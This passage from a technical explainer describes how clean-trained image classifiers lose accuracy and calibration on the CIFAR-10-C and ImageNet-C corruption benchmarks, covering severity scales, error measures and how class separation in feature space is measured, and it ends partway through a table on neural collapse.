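# How image classifiers trained on clean pictures fail on noisy and corrupted ones

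## Clean-trained classifiers and the CIFAR-10-C benchmark

An image classifier takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are chains of simple arithmetic steps called layers. The layers contain thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which are set by training on labelled examples. A clean-trained classifier is a network trained only on undistorted pictures. It does well on new pictures of the same quality but makes more mistakes on pictures with noise, blur, fog or heavy compression, and the mistakes increase as the distortion gets stronger.

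Images of one class normally form a group in the network's internal representation, and these groups become less distinct over the same range of distortion in which accuracy falls. A network can misclassify images because their groups overlap, or because the groups are still separate but have shifted to where the last layer assigns them to the wrong class, so the loss of distinctness may not fully account for the loss of accuracy. Much of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, and CIFAR-10-C, a set of distorted copies of its test images.

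### One image on its way through a network

Alex Krizhevsky, who made CIFAR-10 with Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton, describes it as 60,000 colour images in ten classes, split into 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. Each image is 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, green and blue value, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and formulas usually divide them by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1.

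*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) tested residual networks (ResNets), a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. A convolutional network slides small filters, here 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern wherever it occurs, and later layers apply filters to the responses of earlier ones. Given a test photograph of a frog, the first layers produce 16 maps of 32 × 32 responses, one map per filter. Later layers produce 32 maps of 16 × 16 and then 64 maps of 8 × 8, so the network loses detail about position but detects more kinds of pattern. Global average pooling then replaces each of the 64 maps with its mean. The resulting 64 numbers are the image's features, the vector of activations (layer outputs) that the last layer receives.

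The last layer computes ten scores from the features, one per class. These are the logits. If h is the feature vector, the logit of class k is

z(k) = w(k) · h + b(k)

where w(k) is a list of 64 weights and b(k) is a constant. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, but it does not change which class comes out on top. Where the two highest logits are equal, the image sits on the decision boundary, the surface on which the prediction changes. Between any two classes this surface is flat in the space of features. In the space of pixels, with all the earlier layers in between, it can be curved.

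The last layer has a small share of the network's weights, for example 640 of 174,128 in a 14-layer ResNet for CIFAR-10 that *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) describes. Training adjusts all the weights together to give the correct class a high probability on the training images, and the weights don't change afterward. The vectors w(k) therefore fit only the features that clean images produce.

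A network still counts as clean-trained if its training images were randomly cropped and mirrored, which is standard practice. Kaiming He and colleagues, for example, padded each training image by four pixels on every side, cut out a random 32 × 32 window, and sometimes mirrored it. Their 20-layer ResNet misclassified 8.75% of the clean test images, and their best 110-layer ResNet misclassified 6.43%.

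Vision transformers cut the image into square patches, turn each patch into a vector, and at every layer combine each patch's vector with information from all the other patches. They too end in a feature vector and a linear last layer, so the same terms apply.

### Before the benchmark

Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, tested four leading networks on images with blur, noise, altered contrast and two forms of compression, and found the networks most vulnerable to blur and noise. Other groups ran similar tests but chose their own noise levels. *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) added noise to CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, or about 0.016 on a 0-to-1 scale. *Convolutional neural networks with extra-classical receptive fields* (2018) used levels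 from 0.1 to 0.5, apparently on the 0-to-1 scale, so the two studies had no noise level in common. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, list further cases from these years. Hossein Hosseini and co-workers made Google's commercial image-recognition service fail by adding impulse noise, and Igor Vasiljevic and co-workers found that fine-tuning a network on one type of blur was not enough for it to handle other types.

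### How Hendrycks and Dietterich built CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich fixed one set of distortions for everyone to use, to keep researchers from changing the test or picking the results that suited them. Their main dataset, ImageNet-C, is made from ImageNet, which has larger photographs than CIFAR-10 and 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C applies the same types of distortion to the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. In this literature, a corruption changes an image but not its correct label, and it isn't chosen to fool a particular model. There are 15 main corruptions in four groups, plus one extra for each group.

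| Group | Main corruptions | Extra |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | speckle noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | spatter |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | saturation |

Most of the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C imitate something that happens to real photographs. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and impulse noise (scattered pixels with extreme values) can come from bit errors. Fog is a random cloud pattern that differs for every image. The benchmark's categories are a bit loose, and brightness counts as weather because daylight varies.

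Every corruption comes at five severities, from 1 (mild) to 5 (strong). In the data release, Hendrycks and Dietterich's *CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-10-P* (2019), each corruption has its own file, which starts with the 10,000 test images at severity 1 and ends with the same 10,000 at severity 5. Each file therefore holds 50,000 images, and the main fifteen corruptions total 750,000. All the corruptions share one label file. Because each corrupted image is a copy of a test image, a researcher can run both through the same network and compare their feature vectors as well as the predictions.

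Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly, because a network fitted to them would look more robust than it is. They provide four extra corruptions for choosing settings without using the main fifteen. They allow training on other distortions, including uniform noise, but the line is unclear because uniform noise is fairly similar to Gaussian noise, one of the test corruptions. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) were stricter in *AugMix*. Their method trains on mixtures of altered images, but they removed the operations that change contrast, colour, brightness and sharpness, and used no noise or blur.

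### Gaussian noise and its five steps

Gaussian noise is the easiest corruption to write down. For each of the 3,072 values in the image x, draw a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, add it, and clip the result:

x′ = clip(x + σε, 0, 1), with ε drawn from N(0, I)

Clipping sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. Severity changes only σ. The five σ values in the table come from the software package YAMLE, which contains an adaptation of the benchmark's code with separate settings for images of 32 pixels or less. The distance is the straight-line distance between the clean and noisy images, each treated as a point with 3,072 coordinates. Before clipping, each coordinate adds σ² on average to the squared distance, so the typical distance is σ × √3072, or about 55.4σ.

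| Severity | σ (scale 0 to 1) | σ (scale 0 to 255) | Typical pixel distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 10.2 | 2.22 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 15.3 | 3.33 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 20.4 | 4.43 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 23.0 | 4.99 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 25.5 | 5.54 |

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the same distances for standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.10. Because the images have so many dimensions, the distance barely depends on the random draw. At severity 5 it varies by only about 0.07 from one draw to the next, so nearly all noisy copies of an image lie close to the surface of a sphere around it. For comparison, an all-black and an all-white image are 55.4 apart.

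σ rises unevenly with severity. It increases by 0.04 from the clean image to severity 1, then by 0.02 at each of the next two levels and 0.01 at each of the last two. Two fifths of the range therefore lies below severity 1, so if a plot of accuracy against severity drops sharply at first and then flattens out, the spacing may explain part of that shape. The σ values also differ between datasets. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak et al., 2020) lists values from 0.08 to 0.38 for Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C, so the mildest level in ImageNet-C has the same σ as severity 3 in CIFAR-10-C.

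### Equal severity, unequal damage

For other corruptions the severity number controls a different quantity, so the severity levels have no common unit. In YAMLE's settings for small images, the JPEG quality falls from 80 at severity 1 to 40 at severity 5. Pixelation shrinks the image to 30 pixels across at severity 1 and 20 at severity 5, then enlarges it again. The contrast corruption keeps 75% of each pixel's difference from the image's mean colour at severity 1 and 15% at severity 5.

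Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, measured how far each corruption takes an image from its original, using two standard metrics on 500 CIFAR-10 images. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is −10 log₁₀ of the mean squared pixel error, in decibels. A higher PSNR means the image is closer to the original, and a drop of 6 decibels means the typical pixel error has doubled. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns of light and dark, and is 1 for identical images. The table gives PSNR first and SSIM second.

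| Severity | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | JPEG compression | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.1 / 0.89 | 27.8 / 0.93 | 31.2 / 0.95 | 26.2 / 0.96 |
| 2 | 24.6 / 0.82 | 24.4 / 0.86 | 29.4 / 0.94 | 20.3 / 0.86 |
| 3 | 22.1 / 0.74 | 22.7 / 0.79 | 28.9 / 0.93 | 18.0 / 0.76 |
| 4 | 21.2 / 0.71 | 22.7 / 0.79 | 28.3 / 0.92 | 16.6 / 0.67 |
| 5 | 20.3 / 0.67 | 21.4 / 0.73 | 27.6 / 0.91 | 15.1 / 0.54 |

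By PSNR, JPEG compression at its strongest does about as much damage as Gaussian noise at its mildest. Fog at severity 5 has roughly four times the pixel error of JPEG at severity 5. Motion blur has the same PSNR at severities 3 and 4, probably because the code uses the same blur width for both. Only the filter's cut-off changes, from 6 pixels to 8, where the filter's weight is already close to zero. The noise column also provides a check on the five standard deviations. Unclipped noise with σ of 0.04 and 0.10 would give 28.0 and 20.0 decibels. The measured values, 28.1 and 20.3, are slightly higher, as expected, because clipping removes some of the noise.

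A corruption with a larger pixel error is not always harder for a classifier. Fog at severity 5 changes images more than Gaussian noise does on both measures, yet one classifier that Zhang and colleagues tested got 74% of the foggy images right and only 40% of the noisy ones.

### Error measures

E(s, c) is the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s, so accuracy is 1 − E(s, c). The usual summary of CIFAR-10-C results is the plain average of E(s, c) over the five severities and the 15 main corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues call this average the unnormalised corruption error.

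On ImageNet-C the convention is different. Because some corruptions are harder than others, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors A(s, c) of a reference network, AlexNet, from 2012:

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. It is measured relative to AlexNet's error, so it is not an error rate. AlexNet gets 88.6% of images wrong under Gaussian noise, averaged over severities. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80% for that noise, so it gets about 71% of the images wrong. ResNet-50's mCE is 76.7%.

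A second version, the relative mCE, divides the increase in a network's error from clean to corrupted images by AlexNet's increase. ResNet-50 scores 105%. It makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on corrupted images, but its error increases slightly more.

Papers also differ in which severities they report. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses severity 5 only, while *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) pools the 15 corruptions into one test set for each severity. An error rate at severity 5 and an average over all five levels can differ without contradicting each other.

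### Random corruption, adversarial perturbation and covariate shift

The noise in CIFAR-10-C is random, and every classifier gets the same noisy images. An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a particular classifier misclassify a particular image. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the difference as average case versus worst case. Corruption robustness is the probability of a correct answer on a randomly corrupted image, while adversarial robustness depends on whether any error lies within a small distance of the clean image. A network can therefore do well on random noise and still be easy to fool deliberately. For one CIFAR-10 image, Ford and colleagues found an adversarial error at a distance of 0.159 from the clean image. A typical copy with severity 1 noise is 2.22 away, yet the classifier got nearly all such copies right.

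Corruption is a case of what statisticians call covariate shift ("covariates" are the inputs). The distribution of the inputs changes between training and testing, but the rule that links an input to its label does not, so a picture of a frog should still be labelled "frog" when fog is added. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) treat common corruptions this way in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, and Ford and colleagues explicitly assume that corruption leaves the correct label unchanged.

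The assumption that the object is still recognizable becomes less reliable at high severities. *SwordBench* (2026), which uses ImageNet-C, leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often hides the object. The strongest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C has only about a quarter of the standard deviation of its ImageNet-C counterpart, but a 32-by-32-pixel image also has less detail to lose. If a corruption has removed the detail needed to recognize the object, the error isn't evidence of a fault in the network, because no classifier could have done better.

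## How accuracy falls as corruption gets more severe

An ordinary network trained on clean images classifies about 87% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly at severity 1 and about 56% at severity 5. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, measured this by running a public WideResNet-28-10 checkpoint, with standard training on clean CIFAR-10, on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity. WideResNet-28-10 is a 28-layer residual network with many more filters per layer than usual. Mahfoozi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, report similar figures for a small transformer trained only on clean CIFAR-10, averaged over the 15 main corruptions and the four extras.

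| Severity | WideResNet-28-10, 15 corruptions | Small transformer, 19 corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.9% | 68.1% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 63.7% |
| 3 | 74.9% | 60.5% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 56.4% |
| 5 | 56.5% | 50.3% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy. The transformer gets 71.5% of clean images right, 19 points below the WideResNet, but by severity 5 the gap has shrunk to 6 points.

The WideResNet's average accuracy falls 5.6 points between severities 1 and 2, then 6.4, 7.3 and 11.2 points at the next three levels. The drops get larger even though Gaussian noise grows in smaller steps toward the top of its scale. Other corruptions, such as contrast, probably account for the larger drops at high severity.

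### From brightness to glass blur

Accuracy varies widely between corruptions, which the average doesn't show. In *ODF-Net*, Patel, Kaphle and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 on clean CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs (passes through the training set), as baselines for their own design. They didn't crop or mirror the training images, so both networks reach only 86.3% on clean test images. The table gives the networks' accuracy for each corruption, averaged over the five severities and three training runs.

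| Corruption | ResNet-18 | Points lost from clean | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 84.2% | 2.1 | 83.6% |
| JPEG compression | 79.1% | 7.2 | 78.0% |
| Fog | 75.6% | 10.7 | 75.5% |
| Defocus blur | 75.3% | 11.0 | 74.4% |
| Elastic transformation | 75.3% | 11.0 | 74.5% |
| Snow | 72.7% | 13.6 | 70.9% |
| Pixelation | 72.5% | 13.8 | 71.6% |
| Frost | 71.3% | 15.0 | 69.6% |
| Zoom blur | 70.1% | 16.2 | 69.1% |
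| Shot noise | 68.1% | 18.2 | 65.8% |
| Motion blur | 67.4% | 18.9 | 66.8% |
| Contrast | 64.1% | 22.2 | 63.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 62.4% | 23.9 | 59.2% |
| Impulse noise | 61.9% | 24.4 | 62.7% |
| Glass blur | 52.3% | 34.0 | 50.4% |

Changes in brightness barely lower the ResNet-18's accuracy. Glass blur, which imitates a view through frosted glass, lowers it sixteen times as much. The ResNet-50 has more layers but does slightly worse than the ResNet-18 on 14 of the 15 corruptions.

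An average over severities doesn't show where accuracy falls, but the ResNet-18's average on glass blur is low enough to show that the damage begins by severity 3. If the first three severities did no harm and the last two reduced the model to guessing, its average would be 55.8%, and the actual figure is lower.

Noise also lowers accuracy substantially even at low severity. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) trained a ResNet-18 with standard augmentation to 94.1% accuracy on clean images. Its accuracy fell to 84% on the three noise corruptions at severity 1, the mildest level in the benchmark.

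Fog and contrast corruptions reduce accuracy only slightly at low severity. Guha Majumdar and Saha's WideResNet keeps an accuracy of at least 90% for brightness up to severity 3, fog up to severity 2, and contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. But contrast has one of the lowest averages in the table, so most of its damage must come at higher severities. Fog does less harm overall, with the ResNet-18 averaging 11.5 points higher under fog than under contrast. The WideResNet's lowest accuracy across all 75 conditions is 27.1%, for impulse noise at severity 5.

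This order varies across datasets and trained networks. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) sorts corruptions into easy, medium and hard by the accuracy of an unadapted network. On CIFAR-10-C, the three noises make up the hard group. On CIFAR-100-C, the equivalent benchmark with 100 classes, impulse noise is in the easy group and pixelation is in the hard one. But for the ResNet-18 that Patel and colleagues trained on clean CIFAR-100, impulse noise is the worst corruption, at 33.9%. Both CIFAR-100-C results use the same images, so the difference must come from the networks or their training.

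### AlexNet to ResNet

Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2019 and used it to test whether seven years of progress on clean images had also made networks more robust. They tested networks from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50, all trained only on clean ImageNet images. In the table, SqueezeNet is a deliberately small network, and VGG is a plain convolutional design from before ResNet. Batch normalisation layers rescale activations inside the network. The mCE column gives error on corrupted images relative to AlexNet's.

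| Network | Clean error | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8% | 104.4% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8% | 81.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |

Networks that made fewer errors on clean images mostly made fewer on corrupted ones too. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that relative robustness, the increase in error from clean to corrupted images, differed negligibly between networks. Gaussian noise, for example, raises AlexNet's error by 45 percentage points and ResNet-50's by 47. ResNet-50 does better on noisy images because its error on clean images is lower to begin with.

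This comparison somewhat understates ResNet-50's robustness. AlexNet classified only 56.5% of clean images correctly, so it had less accuracy to lose. Under Gaussian noise it kept about 20% of its clean accuracy, while ResNet-50 kept about 38% of its own. ResNet-50 is clearly more robust by that measure, so the finding of little progress depends on counting the percentage points lost rather than the share of accuracy kept.

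ResNet-50 also improved on AlexNet more for some corruptions than for others. Its error was 57% of AlexNet's under brightness changes and 66% under fog, but 85% under elastic transformation and 89% under glass blur.

### Later architectures and large-scale pretraining

ResNet-50 is still a common baseline for ImageNet-C. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a 2026 survey, reports an error rate of 82.0% for it at severity 5 without adaptation. Other kinds of network now do much better, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the architecture.

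Otake, Arakawa and colleagues (2026), in *FDSML*, pretrained a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on computer-generated fractals, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. In pretraining, the baseline networks learned to sort about a million fractals into 1,000 classes. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Its corruption groups differ slightly from the usual ones. For example, noise includes speckle noise, and brightness counts as digital.

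| Images | ResNet-50 | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90.5% | 96.7% |
| Noise | 60.3% | 86.4% |
| Blur | 64.5% | 86.3% |
| Weather | 72.9% | 92.2% |
| Digital | 77.9% | 89.9% |
| Elastic transformation | 78.5% | 90.0% |

Noise lowers the ResNet-50's accuracy by about 30 points and the transformer's by about 10, although neither was pretrained on noisy photographs. The two models differ in pretraining as well as architecture. The transformer was pretrained for 536 epochs and the ResNet-50 for 134, with different optimisers. Without pretraining, ViT-Tiny reached only 76.5% on clean images. Mahfoozi and colleagues' small transformer, also without pretraining, lost 21 points between clean images and severity 5. A transformer without pretraining is therefore not especially robust, and the pretraining probably matters a good deal.

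Pretraining on images and text from the web has further reduced the drop in accuracy. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, on the fog images of ImageNet-C. On one task, the best model scored 97% to 99% at every severity, and the weakest scored 85% to 89%, no worse than its 85% on clean images. Across all models and tasks, accuracy varied by only 2.2 points over the five severities. In a separate simulation, which thickened the fog until the models were guessing, accuracy varied by 55.4 points.

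The benchmark's fog is thus too thin to make these models fail. It also doesn't thicken steadily with severity. When the same paper converted each severity into an equivalent visibility in metres, visibility decreased steadily for only 52% of the images. Noise remains harder. *SwordBench* reports that CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions, visibly loses accuracy under Gaussian noise from severity 3 of ImageNet-C. None of these models was trained strictly on clean pictures, since a large collection of web images almost certainly includes foggy, blurred and compressed ones.

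### Whether clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy

For some corruptions, clean accuracy predicts corrupted accuracy almost perfectly. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the two for a wide range of classifiers, from nearest-neighbour methods to convolutional networks. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, which bends any trend near the top, so the paper first transformed both accuracies with the probit function. This function converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

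On this scale, a straight line accounts for 99.0% of the variation in the results for CIFAR-10-C fog across 790 models (R² = 0.990), and 94.0% for brightness across 519 models (R² = 0.940). For fog, changing a model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training moved the model along the line but not off it. So a classifier of the usual kind that is more accurate on clean images will also be more accurate in fog, by a predictable amount.

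Gaussian noise is the most notable exception. Miller and colleagues trace this to covariance, the pattern of how much images vary in each direction of pixel space. A simplified case shows the idea. Suppose a classifier reduces each image to one number, with two classes centred at +m and −m and a standard deviation of s around each centre. If Φ is the cumulative bell curve, its accuracy is Φ(m/s). Noise with standard deviation t in that number reduces the accuracy to

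Φ(m / √(s² + t²))

Two classifiers with equal clean accuracy can respond to noise very differently, because real images vary far more in coarse patterns than in fine ones. For example, a classifier that relies on a coarse pattern, with m = 0.6 and s = 0.3, and one that relies on fine detail, with m = 0.1 and s = 0.05, both get 97.7% of clean images right. With noise of t = 0.1, the first gets 97.1% and the second 81.4%. If images varied equally in every direction, s would be the same for all classifiers, noise would shrink every m/s by the same factor, and the straight line would still hold.

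Networks with nearly the same clean accuracy can differ much more on some corruptions. Patel and colleagues trained their ResNet-18 three times, changing only the random seed. The standard deviation between runs was 0.3 points on clean images and 0.1 on defocus blur, but 3.8 on Gaussian noise and 3.0 on glass blur. Otake and colleagues gave two ResNet-50s different kinds of fractal pretraining, and their clean accuracies were 90.50% and 90.53%. The second was 8.4 points better on blur and 3.6 points worse on noise.

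### Confidence falls more slowly than accuracy

A classifier's confidence is the softmax probability of the class it predicts. The classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin b by its number of predictions n(b):

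ECE = Σ (n(b) / N) × |accuracy(b) − confidence(b)|

Mitra and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models trained on clean images became miscalibrated on corrupted ones, and corrections fitted after training did not reliably work on shifted data. Mahfoozi and colleagues give recent figures by severity. The table compares their ordinary transformer with SGPA, an earlier method, and RFF-GPA, their own. Both methods modify the transformer's attention layers to estimate their own uncertainty. The values are expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points, averaged over the 19 corruptions.

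| Model | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 6.5 | 7.9 | 10.6 | 13.1 | 16.4 | 20.9 |
| SGPA | 2.5 | 5.5 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 13.0 | 16.1 |
| RFF-GPA | 4.6 | 4.7 | 7.4 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 16.0 |

Mahfoozi and colleagues attribute the worsening in the ordinary transformer to overconfidence. Its accuracy dropped from 71.5% to 50.3%, while its average confidence dropped only from about 78% to 71%, if overconfidence accounts for nearly all the ECE. Good calibration on clean images doesn't prevent calibration from worsening. SGPA has the lowest ECE on clean images, but its ECE is more than six times as high at severity 5. A model can also have a low ECE by being unsure about everything, and SGPA is the least accurate of the three, with 44.1% accuracy at severity 5.

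The ordinary transformer also assigns less probability to the correct class. The typical (geometric mean) probability falls from 43% on clean images to 18% at severity 5. A uniform guess over ten classes would give 10%. The negative log-likelihood, which is the average of −log of the correct class's probability, rises from 0.84 to 1.72.

An overconfident network could still be useful if its wrong answers had lower confidence than its right ones. Mitra and colleagues tested this with a cascade, in which a small network answers when its confidence is at least 70% and otherwise passes the image to the ResNet-18. They scored how well the small network's confidence identified the images to pass on, with 0 for random choice and 1 for ideal choice. The score fell from 0.69 on clean images to about 0.35 under noise, even though they had fine-tuned the small network to give low confidence when it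 was wrong. However, *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Roy, Moulick and colleagues, 2026) found that correct predictions on 75,000 ImageNet-C images still tended to have lower entropy, meaning that the probability was concentrated on fewer classes.

### Why published figures differ

Accuracy figures from different papers are most often not comparable because the papers test at different severities. Guha Majumdar and Saha's WideResNet scores 56.5% at severity 5 and 73.5% averaged over all five severities. Papers on test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model with unlabelled test images, often report only severity 5. *SPeaR* (2026) also reports only severity 5, but it uses a ResNet-26 for CIFAR-10-C, so its baseline is not comparable with the WideResNet's score either.

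Average accuracy also depends on which corruptions are included. Guha Majumdar and Saha ran some of their tests on six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, where the unadapted WideResNet averaged 68.5% accuracy. Over all 15 corruptions at the same two severities, it averages 65.7%. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) also reports six corruptions, but only four of them match Guha Majumdar and Saha's six.

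Training augmentation can change a classifier's accuracy before any corruption by several percentage points. Patel and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained without cropping or mirroring, gets 86.3% of clean images right, while Mitra and colleagues' ResNet-18, trained with standard augmentation, gets 94.1%. The first was trained for 40 epochs and the second for 200, so augmentation may not explain the whole gap.

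Results for the same architecture are sometimes hard to reconcile. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) lists a ResNet-50 with 42.2% accuracy under CIFAR-10-C Gaussian noise at severity 2 and 31.2% at severity 3. Patel and colleagues' ResNet-50 averages 59.2% over all five severities. An average over severities is usually close to the severity 3 figure (the WideResNet averages 73.5% and scores 74.9% at severity 3), so the choice of severities can't explain a gap of 28 points. Differences in training or in how the images are fed into the network are a more likely cause.

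Inputs can also differ in image size. Patel and colleagues replaced the 7 × 7 filters in the first layer of their ResNets, which suit large photographs, with 3 × 3 filters that keep the full 32 × 32 resolution. Many networks pretrained on ImageNet take images 224 pixels across, so researchers enlarge the CIFAR-10-C images sevenfold. Each noisy pixel then becomes a patch about seven pixels wide, which changes the pattern that reaches the network's first filters. Adding the noise after enlarging the image would probably make the test much easier, because each original pixel would cover 49 pixels with independent noise, and averaging them would cut the noise's standard deviation to a seventh.

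Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs. A researcher who adds the same noise to clean images without compressing them afterward is testing on slightly different images, and can get slightly different accuracy.

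## What class separation means and how it is measured

Accuracy measures only how often a network is right, so it can't show whether its errors come from classes that overlap or from classes that have shifted but are still separate. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the network's features.

### Class means, scatter and the Fisher ratio

Take N images with feature vectors h(1) to h(N), of which N(c) belong to class c. The class mean μ(c) is the average feature vector of class c, and the global mean μ is the average over all the images. Two sums describe how the classes lie:

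within-class scatter = Σ ‖h(i) − μ(c)‖², over all images i, where c is the class of image i

between-class scatter = Σ N(c) ‖μ(c) − μ‖², over all classes c

Within-class scatter measures how far the features of images lie from their own class mean. Between-class scatter measures how far the class means lie from the global mean, and so how far apart they are on average. The two add up to the total squared distance of the features from the global mean. The Fisher ratio F is the between-class scatter divided by the within-class scatter. *TGO-III* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) uses these definitions to follow how class groups form in a vision transformer during training.

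The ratio F doesn't depend on the scale of the features. Doubling every feature vector doubles the distance between the class means without separating the classes any better. It also multiplies both kinds of scatter by four, so F stays the same.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a network has a single feature and two equally common classes. The feature follows a bell curve in each class, with means at −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. The trained classifier predicts the left-hand class below 0 and the right-hand class above 0. It misclassifies the 2.3% of images whose feature lies more than two standard deviations from their class mean, toward the other class. The table shows how three changes affect this arrangement.

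| Case | Means | Standard deviation | F | Error with the boundary at 0 | Error with the best boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | −2 and +2 | 1 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Means move together | −1 and +1 | 1 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Spread grows | −2 and +2 | 2 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| All classes shift alike | 0 and +4 | 1 | 4 | 25.0% | 2.3% |

Halving the distance between the class means and doubling the spread have the same effect on the error, because the error depends only on how many standard deviations lie between a class mean and the boundary. The classes now overlap, and no other boundary would give an error below 15.9%.

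Moving both classes by +2 causes more errors than either of these changes, yet leaves the classes as separate as before. The left-hand class is now centered on the boundary, so the classifier gets half of it wrong. It gets almost none of the right-hand class wrong, so the average error is about 25%. Moving the boundary to +2 would bring the error back to 2.3%. Nearly all the errors are left-hand images given the right-hand label, whereas overlap produces equal numbers of errors in both directions.

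A corruption can change a network's features in any of these ways, or in several at once. Re-centring corrects only a shift common to all classes. It subtracts the test images' average feature vector from each image's feature vector before the last layer, and it needs no labels. In the shifted case the average is +2, so subtracting it returns the means to −2 and +2. When the means move closer together or the spread grows, the average is still 0 and re-centring changes nothing. If a corruption halves the distance between the means and also shifts both classes by +2, the error is 42.1%. Re-centring lowers it to 15.9%, and the remaining errors come from overlap between the classes.

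*NEO* (2025), a test-time adaptation method, re-centres features by subtracting their running average over all test images so far, and leaves the network's weights unchanged. It assumes that the features of clean images average to zero. If they don't, the correct amount to subtract is the corrupted average minus the clean average.

Re-centring also relies on the test images containing the classes in their usual proportions. *The Batch Size Can Be One* (2026) points out that when images arrive one class at a time, the running mean reflects the current class rather than the shift. An uneven mixture can also raise the error. If 90% of the shifted images belonged to the right-hand class, the error without re-centring would be 5%. Re-centring would subtract the average feature, 3.6, which would move the right-hand class to +0.4, close to the boundary, and raise the error to 31%.

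In a network with ten classes, a common shift d adds w(k) · d to the logit of class k. This amount is the same for every image, so the shift is equivalent to changing the ten constants b(k) in the last layer. If all ten amounts are equal, the shift does no harm. Otherwise, it favours the classes whose weight vectors point in the direction of the shift.

The scatter measured on corrupted images depends on which class means are used. In the shifted example, the average squared distance between an image and its class mean is still 1 if the mean is computed from the shifted images, but it is 1 + 2² = 5 if the mean is computed from the clean ones. Using the clean means would lower the Fisher ratio from 4 to 0.8, even though the classes overlap no more than before.

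### Neural collapse

A network often separates the classes in its training images almost perfectly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of convolutional networks on seven datasets, including CIFAR-10. They kept training after the networks had almost stopped making mistakes on the training images, and found that the features gradually settled into a simple, symmetric arrangement, which they called neural collapse and described by four properties. C is the number of classes, and Σ_W is the within-class covariance, a matrix that describes how much the features vary around their class means in every direction.

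| Property | What happens as training continues | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | The features of each class contract to the class mean | Σ_W → 0 |
| NC2 | The class means spread evenly, at equal distances from the global mean and equal angles to one another | cosine of each angle → −1/(C − 1) |
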